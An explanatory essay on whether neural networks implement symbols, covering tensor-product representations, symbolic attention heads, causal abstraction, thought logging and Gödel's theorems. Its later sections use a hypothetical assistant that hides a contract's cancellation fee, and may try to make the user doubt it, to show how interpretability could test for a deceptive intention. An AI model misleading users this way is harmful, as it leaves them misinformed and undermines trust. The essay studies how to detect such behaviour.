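Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow on a network made of an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. One of their networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The experimenters first guess which fillers and roles the vector contains, such as each letter paired with its position. They then keep the network fixed and use gradient descent to find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the equation's result as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they feed the equation's vectors to the decoder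 in place of the encoder's and count how often the entire output is correct.

The equation failed with some choices of role. It was a poor substitute for the reversing network's encoder when each letter's role was its position counted from the left. Counting from the right worked much better, which makes sense for reversal. Using positions from both ends worked best, with at least 99.98% of outputs correct in each of ten copies of the network. A larger number of adjustable weights doesn't explain this success, because roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse even though there were 729 of them, compared with 21 for positions from both ends.

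McCoy and his co-authors repeated the test on four kinds of network and three tasks. When positions were counted from both ends, the average was 97.3% in the weakest of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the other eleven. They also trained networks to alphabetize letters, a task for which the input order is irrelevant. An equation without positions did reasonably well on these networks, so the networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

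Language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token in every layer and none for the sentence as a whole. But the vector for the final full stop can draw on all the words before it. McCoy and colleagues took these vectors from seven open models, trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from them, and then replaced them with vectors computed from their equation. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstructions were still perfect for every model. For lists of three to five nouns, the equation's vectors worked about as well as the real ones.

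Because the decoder was new, this result shows what the vectors contain but not how the language model uses them. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for every token that varied between prompts with vectors computed from the equation, and GPT-OSS itself produced the answers. The best version of the equation used task-specific roles, such as "adjective describing the object", and was based on the assumption that each token's vector also encodes the tokens before it. With this version, accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

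### Moving "clever"

If GPT-OSS relies on this structure, changing one term of the equation should change its answers in a predictable way. Take the input "The spy helped the clever poet". The experimenters remove "clever" from one role and add it in another:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ object's adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject's adjective)

They do this in every layer and for every token whose vector should contain a trace of "clever". The model should then respond as if the input had been "The clever spy helped the poet", so if asked for the passive, it should produce "The poet was helped by the clever spy". Moving an adjective this way had the intended effect 98% of the time when the task was to put sentences into the present tense. The average over 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%.

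McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits changed grammatical structure or only shifted word positions by comparing edits that respected sentence structure with edits that respected only word order. The structural edits worked, and most of the word-order edits failed. The exceptions were in sentences with relative clauses, where the word-order edits succeeded about half the time in one condition. Editing only the vectors of the word in question was usually enough to replace one word with another, but was much less effective for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

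This doesn't rule out a network with separate codes for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, because an equation with enough freedom could reproduce those too. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some word-position pairs while fitting the equation. For example, they might fit it to sentences with "scientist" only in other positions, then use it to predict the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. If the network coded each pair separately, the equation could match withheld words to their positions only by chance, which for three words means being right one time in six. The equation did far better than that for almost every network, with GPT-OSS's arithmetic among the few exceptions.

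This is direct evidence of the systematic representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. It is also puzzling, because many networks behave unsystematically. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop well-structured codes only for the combinations in its training data. The pairs they withheld from the equation were ones the network had already learned to handle. So the result shows that the codes for familiar combinations follow a pattern, but not that the network can extend the pattern to new ones.

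McCoy and colleagues also limit their claim to the finished vectors. They don't explain how a network produces them or suggest that it literally multiplies fillers by roles. The equation may contain more information than the network does. For example, an equation with positions counted from both ends would fit a network that used only positions counted from the left. People also chose the roles by hand, for tasks so regular that a short program could solve each one perfectly.

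The equation fits the sentence vectors less closely than the substitution results suggest. Zhang and McCoy found that it accounts for above 90% of the variation between vectors in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but the figure was only above 60% for three language models. The rest may be noise or information that these simple tasks don't require. A substitute that preserves a model's arithmetic could still discard something that matters when the model gives advice.

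### A circuit that works with variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the processing itself. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. With invented words in place of theirs, the two patterns look like this:

| Pattern | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
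|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp fox lamp | tin oak tin | rug pea | rug |
| ABB | lamp fox fox | tin oak oak | rug pea | pea |

Yang and colleagues drew the words at random, so associations between words couldn't help the model, yet it was right 95% of the time. Psychologists had earlier used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that human thought uses symbols.

A transformer layer runs many copies of the attention step in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own tables for computing queries, keys and values. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that solve the puzzle in sequence.

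In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. In "lamp fox lamp" (ABA), the second "lamp" attends to the first, and in "lamp fox fox" (ABB), the second "fox" attends to the first. On Yang and colleagues' account, the head passes on the position of the matching word, not the word itself. The last words of "lamp fox lamp" and "tin oak tin" then carry the same mark, which we can call A, while the last words of "lamp fox fox" and "tin oak oak" carry a different mark, B.

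In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each finished example and pick up its mark. They predict whether an A or a B comes next before the model has selected a word. Ordinary induction heads, which were already known, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Copying would not help here because the third example consists of new words. The two kinds of head are largely distinct, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores that identify them.

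In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the predicted mark back into a word. If the mark is A, they attend to "rug" and copy it, and if it is B, they attend to "pea". Programmers call this dereferencing, which means using a variable to fetch the value stored under it.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "lamp fox lamp" and "fox lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the word stands for A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the output of particular heads from one run into the other, the model's output shifted towards the answer that the other rule requires. They also disabled the heads one by one, starting with those that had the largest effect, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers did this only when almost no heads were left.

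The marks were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the abstraction and induction heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements the scheme approximately. They suggest that this remaining information might explain why a language model's reasoning sometimes varies with the subject matter when only the logical form should affect it.

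### How training produces such mechanisms

Yang and colleagues examined Llama3-70B after it had been trained. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked a much smaller transformer throughout its training. The model read 17-line programs containing lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and had to give the value of a variable such as z. To answer correctly, it had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant lines.

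For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and about 12% of its answers were right. It then learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut raised accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start near the top of these programs. Much later in training, accuracy climbed above 99.9% for chains of every length.

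Wu and colleagues traced the new mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying the resulting vectors, one position at a time, into a run on the original program. The number moves from one assignment to the next through successive layers, until heads in the last layer carry it to where the answer appears. The network uses each token's vector as a memory cell that later layers can read and write. Numbers and variable names occupy different parts of this memory. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

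However, the finished network still mostly relied on the shortcut when the answer was on the first line. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated what pushes a network towards a general mechanism. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, with one finished example in each prompt. To detect a mark for the rule, they averaged a network's vectors at the example's third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts built from the same words. On a new ABA prompt, they then made this change at the third word in every layer:

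new vector = old vector − ABA average + ABB average

On ABB prompts they did the reverse. The words in the prompt stay the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that the network stores the rule independently of the words and uses it to choose its answer.

The flip rate was near 0% in networks trained on only 200 examples and reached 100% in those trained on 100,000 or more. The networks with few examples also failed on new prompts, so their lack of a general mechanism is unsurprising. In a more informative experiment, Li and Webb tied a proportion of the words to one role in training, so that some appeared only as A and others only as B. When every word is tied, the third word is enough to identify the rule, and a network can succeed without comparing words. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts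 stayed nearly perfect however many words they tied, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no tied words to near 0% with all of them tied.

Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the tied words. When training had tied every word, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, although they had done well on ordinary prompts. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the swap even then, perhaps because learning a separate association for each of thousands of words is harder than learning the rule.

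The flip rates in this experiment also come from prompts with swapped roles, so they don't directly show how the networks handled ordinary ones. Another comparison helps show this. With 100 words and none of them tied, two-rule networks that had just reached 95% accuracy had a flip rate of only 5%. When Li and Webb trained on ten rules (with slightly longer sequences), the flip rate was 95%. The two-rule networks also developed the general mechanism, but only after training had continued long after their accuracy levelled off.

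The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb trained plain multilayer perceptrons, in which layers of units feed into one another with no attention step, and the flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Attention was therefore not essential to this result, although Griffiths and colleagues had pointed to its resemblance to a computer's memory addressing. The perceptrons needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer, and tying words to roles lowered their flip rate in the same way.

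However, a network can meet the flip-rate standard with a single mark that has two possible values, which is only a small part of a symbol system. Li and Webb's transformers developed abstraction heads but not the induction and retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. It is still unknown how the perceptrons carry out the task.

### Symbols, near-symbols or a convenient description

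One can read these results in three ways. The networks may implement symbol systems, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said any successful network would have to. They may only approximate such systems. Or symbols may just be a convenient way to describe what networks do, as it can be convenient to say that a chess program "wants" something. Many connectionists have favoured something like this view, and McClelland and others wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

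*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes networks built by hand to implement symbolic programs fully. It introduces a programming language made of condition-and-action rules, and compilers that turn any program in that language into the weights of a modified transformer. For example, given a prompt that pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", such a network can rearrange a new sentence in the same way. The network's behaviour matches the symbolic program exactly, and its designers know what every connection contributes. This proves that a network very like a transformer can implement symbols, but not that training produces such a network.

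The trained networks do not meet this standard. Edits to GPT-OSS fail about one time in ten, and in Llama3-70B the variables carry traces of particular words. None of these experiments found anything in a trained network comparable to a laptop's circuits, which restore each voltage to a clean 0 or 1 at every step so that small errors don't accumulate. A defender of full implementation could argue that every physical computer is imperfect, and that a laptop still runs its program even though its voltages fluctuate, but this argument leaves out the laptop's error correction.

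The view that symbols are only a convenient description can explain why a symbolic equation fits a network well, since a flexible enough equation will fit many things. But it gives no reason to expect that subtracting one calculated vector and adding another will move an adjective to a different noun, or that swapping two averages will reverse a rule. Those interventions worked because the networks' behaviour depends on the structure the experimenters had described.

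The remaining possibility is that networks approach symbol systems as a limit without reaching it. McCoy and colleagues also conclude this, and they adopt Smolensky's term for the view, limitivism. Their most interesting evidence comes from a decoder trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the real full-stop vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the equation's vectors, which it had never seen in training. This is probably because the real vectors follow the equation imperfectly and the decoder had learned to rely on the regular part, so it did better without the noise.

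The approximate reading is the best supported for the tasks these researchers tested, but it may not hold for everything a language model does. McCoy and colleagues think the departures from strict symbols may be useful, because they could let a model combine rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language. Griffiths and colleagues also expect the truth to lie between full implementation and no symbols at all. They add that the field still needs an account of when one system counts as implementing another, which is part of a wider question about when a higher-level description is true of a system.

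### Same answers, different mechanisms

For alignment, whether a mechanism is called symbolic matters less than which inputs it works on. Ordinary test scores gave no reason to prefer one of Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks to another. The difference appeared only when Li and Webb swapped the roles.

Something similar could happen when developers train an assistant not to deceive its user. Suppose nearly all the training examples about deception show a user asking for help misleading somebody else, and the preferred reply declines. One assistant might learn to avoid creating false beliefs in anyone, while another might learn only to decline when a user makes this kind of request. Both would pass a test drawn from similar examples, but they would behave differently when a company's system prompt asks the assistant to mislead the user, which is the case the requirement is about.

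Li and Webb's results suggest that varying the training examples could remedy this, if each party appears in every role and no surface feature reveals the answer. Nobody knows how much variety honesty would require. Li and Webb's puzzles have at most ten rules, whereas deception takes far more forms, and no one has a list of the features a model might use as a shortcut.

Looking inside the model could help, since a test like the flip rate can show a difference that ordinary scores don't. But the network Wu and colleagues studied kept its old shortcut alongside the general mechanism. So researchers who found a general mechanism for honesty in an assistant would still have to determine which prompts the assistant uses it on.

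## Levels of description, and when a higher level is real

We can describe a laptop playing chess in terms of its voltages, its program instructions or its plan to trap a bishop. These are three levels of description of the same machine. We can check the voltages with a meter, but it is less obvious how to check whether the laptop really has a plan, or whether a language model really has a rule, a belief or an intention.

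### Ants and active symbols

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, explored the problem through a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In it, an anteater has a friend called Aunt Hillary, who is an ant colony. The anteater talks with her by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants rearrange themselves, although no single ant understands anything. The ants form teams, the teams form larger teams that carry information around the colony, and the highest-level patterns stand for things in the world. Aunt Hillary's character depends on this organisation and not on the particular ants. The same ants had earlier formed a colony with a quite different personality, but a flood broke it up and they later regrouped as Aunt Hillary.

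Hofstadter thought that neurons are related to thoughts roughly as ants are to their colony. He used the term "active symbol" for a recurring large-scale pattern of neural activity that stands for something, such as one's grandmother, and tends to set off other such patterns. Newell and Simon's symbols, by contrast, do nothing until a program operates on them. In *Waking Up from the Boolean Dream*, an essay from the early 1980s, Hofstadter argued that nothing in the brain manipulates active symbols, and that the regularities of thought emerge from huge numbers of small events that mean nothing individually.

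This puts him in neither camp. He rejected the symbolic view that a programmer could write down the rules of thought directly, because he thought the rules exist only at a lower level. But he also thought that a complete account of the neurons would not explain the mind, just as a reader could not learn what Aunt Hillary had said from a record of every ant's movements. His position leaves open how to tell a real active symbol from a pattern that an observer merely reads into the activity, since the anteater might be imagining the whole conversation.

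### What makes the higher description true

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr set out the levels of analysis that Griffiths and colleagues borrowed. The top level specifies what a system computes and why, the middle level gives the representations and the algorithm, and the bottom level describes the hardware. A cash register, for example, adds prices, and it can do so in decimal or binary, with gears or chips. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a researcher can be right about the task and wrong about the algorithm. The claim that a network adds three numbers therefore needs different evidence from the claim that it adds the first two and then the third, and only the second claim is about what happens inside the network.

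In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Smolensky placed a subconceptual level between neurons and concepts. Its units don't individually stand for anything people have a word for, and a concept is a pattern over many of them. He held that the exact laws apply at this level and that rules about concepts are approximations, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The lower level explains where those rules break down.

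The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether a higher level is real mainly by whether it helps us predict behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He didn't regard such beliefs as mere fictions. He imagines Martians who can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers by calculating the path of every particle on Earth. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

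If an examination of a network finds no internal state that plays the part of a certain belief, the claim that its algorithm, in Marr's sense, uses that belief would be false. Dennett could still attribute the belief to the network as long as doing so predicted its behavior. Relying on this is risky because two systems that have behaved identically so far can diverge in a new situation, as Li and Webb's networks did when the words swapped roles.

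### What a compiler drops

Ordinary software has levels too, and the relation between them is well understood. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that adds up a list of prices in a variable called "total". A compiler translates this source code into machine code, the binary instructions that the processor runs. The compiler discards comments, usually drops the variable's name, and may produce identical instructions for two differently written loops. So one cannot always recover the source code from the machine code.

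The source code also omits details such as which part of the processor holds the running total and what lies next to the list in memory. This is usually an advantage, since the programmer can predict the total without knowing them. But in some languages an attacker can make a faulty program write past the end of a list and overwrite whatever comes next, and predicting the result then requires looking at the lower level.

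The variable "total" holds a total because the prices feed into it and the bill comes out of it, not because of its name. If the programmer renamed it "teapot" throughout, the program would run exactly as before.

The source code is a reliable guide to a compiled program because the compiler preserves the behavior the source specifies. Nobody compiled a trained network from a higher-level program, so a researcher who proposes such a program as a description of the network is guessing and needs a way to test the guess.

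### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network works like a program C, which first computes a partial sum S = x + y and then adds z. If so, the activations at some location L should do in the network what S does in C.

To check this, the experimenters run the network on one input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded activations. The correct sum of 1, 2 and 3 is 6. If L holds the partial sum, the network should instead output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This procedure is an interchange intervention. The hypothesis about L requires that, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

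C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

where N is the network. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs.

A single pair can mislead. With these particular numbers, the output is 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. Replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 6, 9) |
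|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows why the test involves an intervention. Many researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations. A probe might find x + y at a location that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which this happens.

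If every intervention on the program has a matching intervention on the network, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition, which in simplified notation is

τ(result of running N after intervention i) = result of running H after intervention ω(i)

Here H is the high-level program, τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω translates interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers, so changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the program.

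The simplest translation, which assigns each variable in the program its own group of units, is often too simple for trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that is given two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find these results in separate groups of units, but found them after rotating the layer's vector space, which means describing the layer by weighted mixtures of its activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such a rotation by gradient descent. The finding fits Hofstadter's and Smolensky's expectation that representations will be patterns across many units.

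Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers x, y and z, each between 1 and 10, without error. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, "add x and y first" was the best of the three partial-sum hypotheses, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But even this hypothesis was only partly accurate, and the layers did not go through the program's steps one at a time.

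Pîslar and colleagues note that a hypothesis that predicts the results of 70% of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading, so they let different hypotheses cover different inputs. In a second task, on true-or-false logic, no single hypothesis was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs, while one combination was perfectly accurate on 75% and another on 88%. They also point out that the hypothesis that the layer holds everything needed for the answer always scores 100%. That hypothesis doesn't explain how the network works, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis being tested could easily have failed.

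### When the mapping does the work

The rotation in the pair-matching network was a simple translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. There must be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers.

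The adder shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a network never computes x + y, but its activations identify all three inputs. A sufficiently complicated translation can recover x, y and z from the activations, add x and y, and output the result as the "partial sum". When an experimenter swaps that partial sum, the translation can look up activations that will make the network produce the required answer. All the swaps succeed, even though only the translation adds x and y.

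Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, using sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Their high-level algorithm has a variable that records which name is repeated. With a flexible enough translation, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

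Philosophers had met a similar problem before neural networks could do much. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Searle used the wall behind him as an example. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have parts that correspond to the program's parts and that would interact as the program requires even in circumstances that never arise. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because the translations it allows meet causal requirements of this kind.

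One reply is to restrict the translation, usually to linear maps such as rotations. A linear map can do little computation itself, and later layers can easily use information in linear form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition of a representation and also forbids maps that magnify their input. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only in a fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

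But networks may not store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks trained to repeat sequences that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches, by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk, and one of them made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further precautions, including using non-overlapping groups of variables and intervening on several variables at once, but says that these reduce the problem without eliminating it.

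Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a strange translation, but deny that this always explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined. If a child solves the pair-matching task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the verdicts, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. A translation tailored to the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

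Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their flexible translation worked on new sentences containing familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training. So the held-back cases must differ from the rest in a way that matters to the hypothesis, and choosing them at random isn't enough. Testing on such cases is a better safeguard than linearity alone, because it doesn't assume how the network stores information. A researcher can fit the translation on some cases, freeze it, and see whether it still predicts the effects of swaps on the others. McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they withheld word-position pairs from their equation.

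### Which parts of the idea carry over

Trained networks support Hofstadter's claim that a representation can affect what happens next without being a single unit. They also support Marr's distinction between task and algorithm, since networks with the same outputs can compute them differently. A higher-level description of a network can therefore be true in the same sense as one of a compiled program, in that it correctly predicts what will happen when someone intervenes.

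But a compiled program behaves as its source code specifies unless something goes wrong, whereas a description of a trained network may hold for some inputs and not others, as "add x and y first" did for GPT-2. A trained network also may not have a single correct high-level program, since Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithms can fit the same network. Marr's advice to begin with what a system is for is harder to follow for a language model than for a cash register. The designers of a cash register know its purpose, but we can't tell from a language model's training objective, predicting text, which tasks it has learned.

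Peck (2021), in *Scale, abstraction, and connectionist models*, argues that higher levels emerge once a network has enough connections and a suitable way of learning. Scale may well be necessary for the abstractions found in language, but not for higher levels in general. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the pair-matching experiment on a network with only 16 units per layer, they could locate the separate verdicts in its earlier layers using linear maps.

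### Reading beliefs and goals out of a network

The variables so far have been partial sums and verdicts about pairs, but people usually explain one another's actions with beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. For example, a person can believe that it is raining, hope that it is, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

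*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes that researchers try to read such attitudes out of AI systems. They would need to identify whole propositions as well as active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" occur both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". They would also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought logger, a program that uses facts about an AI system's computations and, if necessary, its surroundings to list its attitudes over time. For a chess system, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

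Chalmers draws on two widely held principles to decide what an internal state represents. The state should carry information about a thing by varying with it, and the system should use the state in processing and behaviour directed at that thing. "Total" counted as a total for the same reasons, because of its inputs and outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a representation must be able to be wrong, which is hard to capture. If a network sometimes treats two different objects as the same, a program that includes this quirk will match the network better than one that compares objects correctly. We can call the quirk a mistake only if we prefer the simpler program even though it fits less well.

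Existing methods can partly recover what a network represents. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece into a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Other researchers detect names and countries in a language model's activations, then work out which belong together to form propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Attempts to edit a model's beliefs can produce inconsistent results. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model would advise flying to Rome to see it, but didn't name it when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

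Nearly all of this work concerns states that resemble beliefs rather than goals, which leaves a serious gap for alignment. Chalmers notes that the methods don't obviously extend to goals, partly because a researcher training a probe can check whether a board square is occupied but has no independent record of the system's goals.

Some critics reject the project because, they say, AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers replies that one can define broader attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. Others, following Patricia and Paul Churchland, suspect that belief and desire are crude folk categories that science should replace. Chalmers accepts that the categories may need refining, but doubts that anyone can explain these systems without something like goals and models of the world. He is probably right,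 but a log that uses words like "belief" and "desire" could still make a system seem more like a human mind than the evidence supports.

### "This model intends to deceive"

Return to the assistant whose contract summary left out the cancellation fee. Someone who reads the summary might conclude that the model intends to deceive the user. The omission alone is poor evidence for this, because other explanations predict the same summary. They differ about what happens next:

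| Why the summary omits the fee | The user asks whether leaving early is free | The user mentions having read about a fee |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant represents the contract as having no fee | It says yes | It accepts the correction or disagrees openly |
| It is following an instruction to list only benefits | It mentions the fee | It confirms the fee and returns to the benefits |
| It intends the user to believe there is no fee | It says yes or evades the question | It tries to make the user doubt what they read |

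*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows earlier work in philosophy and AI in defining intention as choice with commitment, and this definition explains the third row. An agent that intends something looks for a way to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and tracks whether it is succeeding. We would therefore expect an assistant with a deceptive intention to avoid sending the user the full contract, and to change tactics if the user becomes suspicious.

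Testing the claim inside the network would require a high-level program with at least three variables: whether the contract has a fee, what the user is likely to believe after a given reply, and what the assistant is trying to get the user to believe. The program chooses a reply that is likely to produce the intended belief. It is deceptive when that belief conflicts with the first variable.

Experimenters can test each variable by swapping in a state recorded in a different conversation. If they replace the state for the assistant's aim with one recorded while it was trying to inform a user fully, the summary should mention the fee. If they replace the state for the user's beliefs with one from a conversation in which the user already knew about the fee, the assistant should start to argue or reassure, even though nothing in the current prompt calls for it. If they replace the state for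 the contract with one from a contract without a fee, the evasions should stop.

The experimenters would then have to keep the translation unchanged and test it on other topics, such as a medicine's side effects or a software fault. If the swaps still worked, "intends to deceive" would support predictions about untested conversations. If they worked only for contracts, a narrower description, such as "hides fees", would be more accurate. The exercise would be worthless if the translation were unrestricted. The honest mistake and the deceptive intention produce the same summary until someone asks a follow-up question, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that an unrestricted translation could make either one fit.

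A negative result would be harder to interpret. An assistant might mislead users through many separate habits, such as leaving out bad news and agreeing with what the user seems to hope, without any single internal state that acts as the goal. Dennett's strategy might still predict its behaviour well, and users would be as badly informed as if it had such a goal. A rule against deceiving users therefore needs to specify whether it forbids a deceptive goal, misleading behaviour or both, because evidence that an assistant lacks the goal doesn't show that it lacks the behaviour.

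## Self-reference in formal systems, and what it proves about machines

Kurt Gödel is in the title of Hofstadter's book because in 1931 he constructed a formula that can be read correctly both as a claim about whole numbers and, on a higher level, as a claim that the formula itself has no proof. Hofstadter based a theory of the self on self-referential loops like this one. Other writers have used Gödel's work, and related results by Alan Turing, to argue that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system. The theorems limit machines that reason by proof, but they don't support most of these larger conclusions.

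### How a formula can be about itself

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further formulas from them. Suppose the system's formulas are about whole numbers. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that formulas about numbers could also be about formulas.

One way to turn a formula into a number is to give each symbol a code, say 1 for "0", 2 for "+" and 3 for "=", and use the codes as exponents on the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 3, 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 270. Facts about symbols become facts about arithmetic. For example, a formula begins with the symbol "0" exactly when its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

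A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Lists can have numbers too, and checking a proof is mechanical, so T can express "p is the number of a proof of formula n" as a long statement about arithmetic. Let Prov(n) stand for "some p is the number of a proof of formula n".

A formula can't simply contain its own number, because the numeral would be longer than the formula. Gödel got round this by substitution. Let sub(n) be the number of the formula that results from taking formula n and replacing its variable x with the numeral for n. Now take the formula

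not Prov(sub(x))

and let a be its number. Replacing x with a gives a sentence, G:

not Prov(sub(a))

By definition, sub(a) is the number of the formula this replacement produces, and that formula is G. So G is true exactly when T has no proof of G, and T can prove this equivalence. The translation between numbers and formulas is mechanical, and Gödel fixed it in advance. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, allowed unrestricted translations, which let them find any algorithm in a network.

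### The incompleteness theorems

Gödel's results apply to T if it meets three conditions:

- A program can check whether a given list of formulas is a proof in T.
- T contains enough arithmetic to confirm the result of any finite calculation.
- T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a formula and its negation.

By the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with a computable set of axioms and enough arithmetic has a sentence in its own language that it neither proves nor refutes. Let T be such a system, and let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G in T". If T proved G, the proof would have a number, and T could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. T would then also prove the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore T has no proof of G, and G is true.

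If T instead proved the negation of G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each number that it does not. Gödel ruled this out with an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency is enough.

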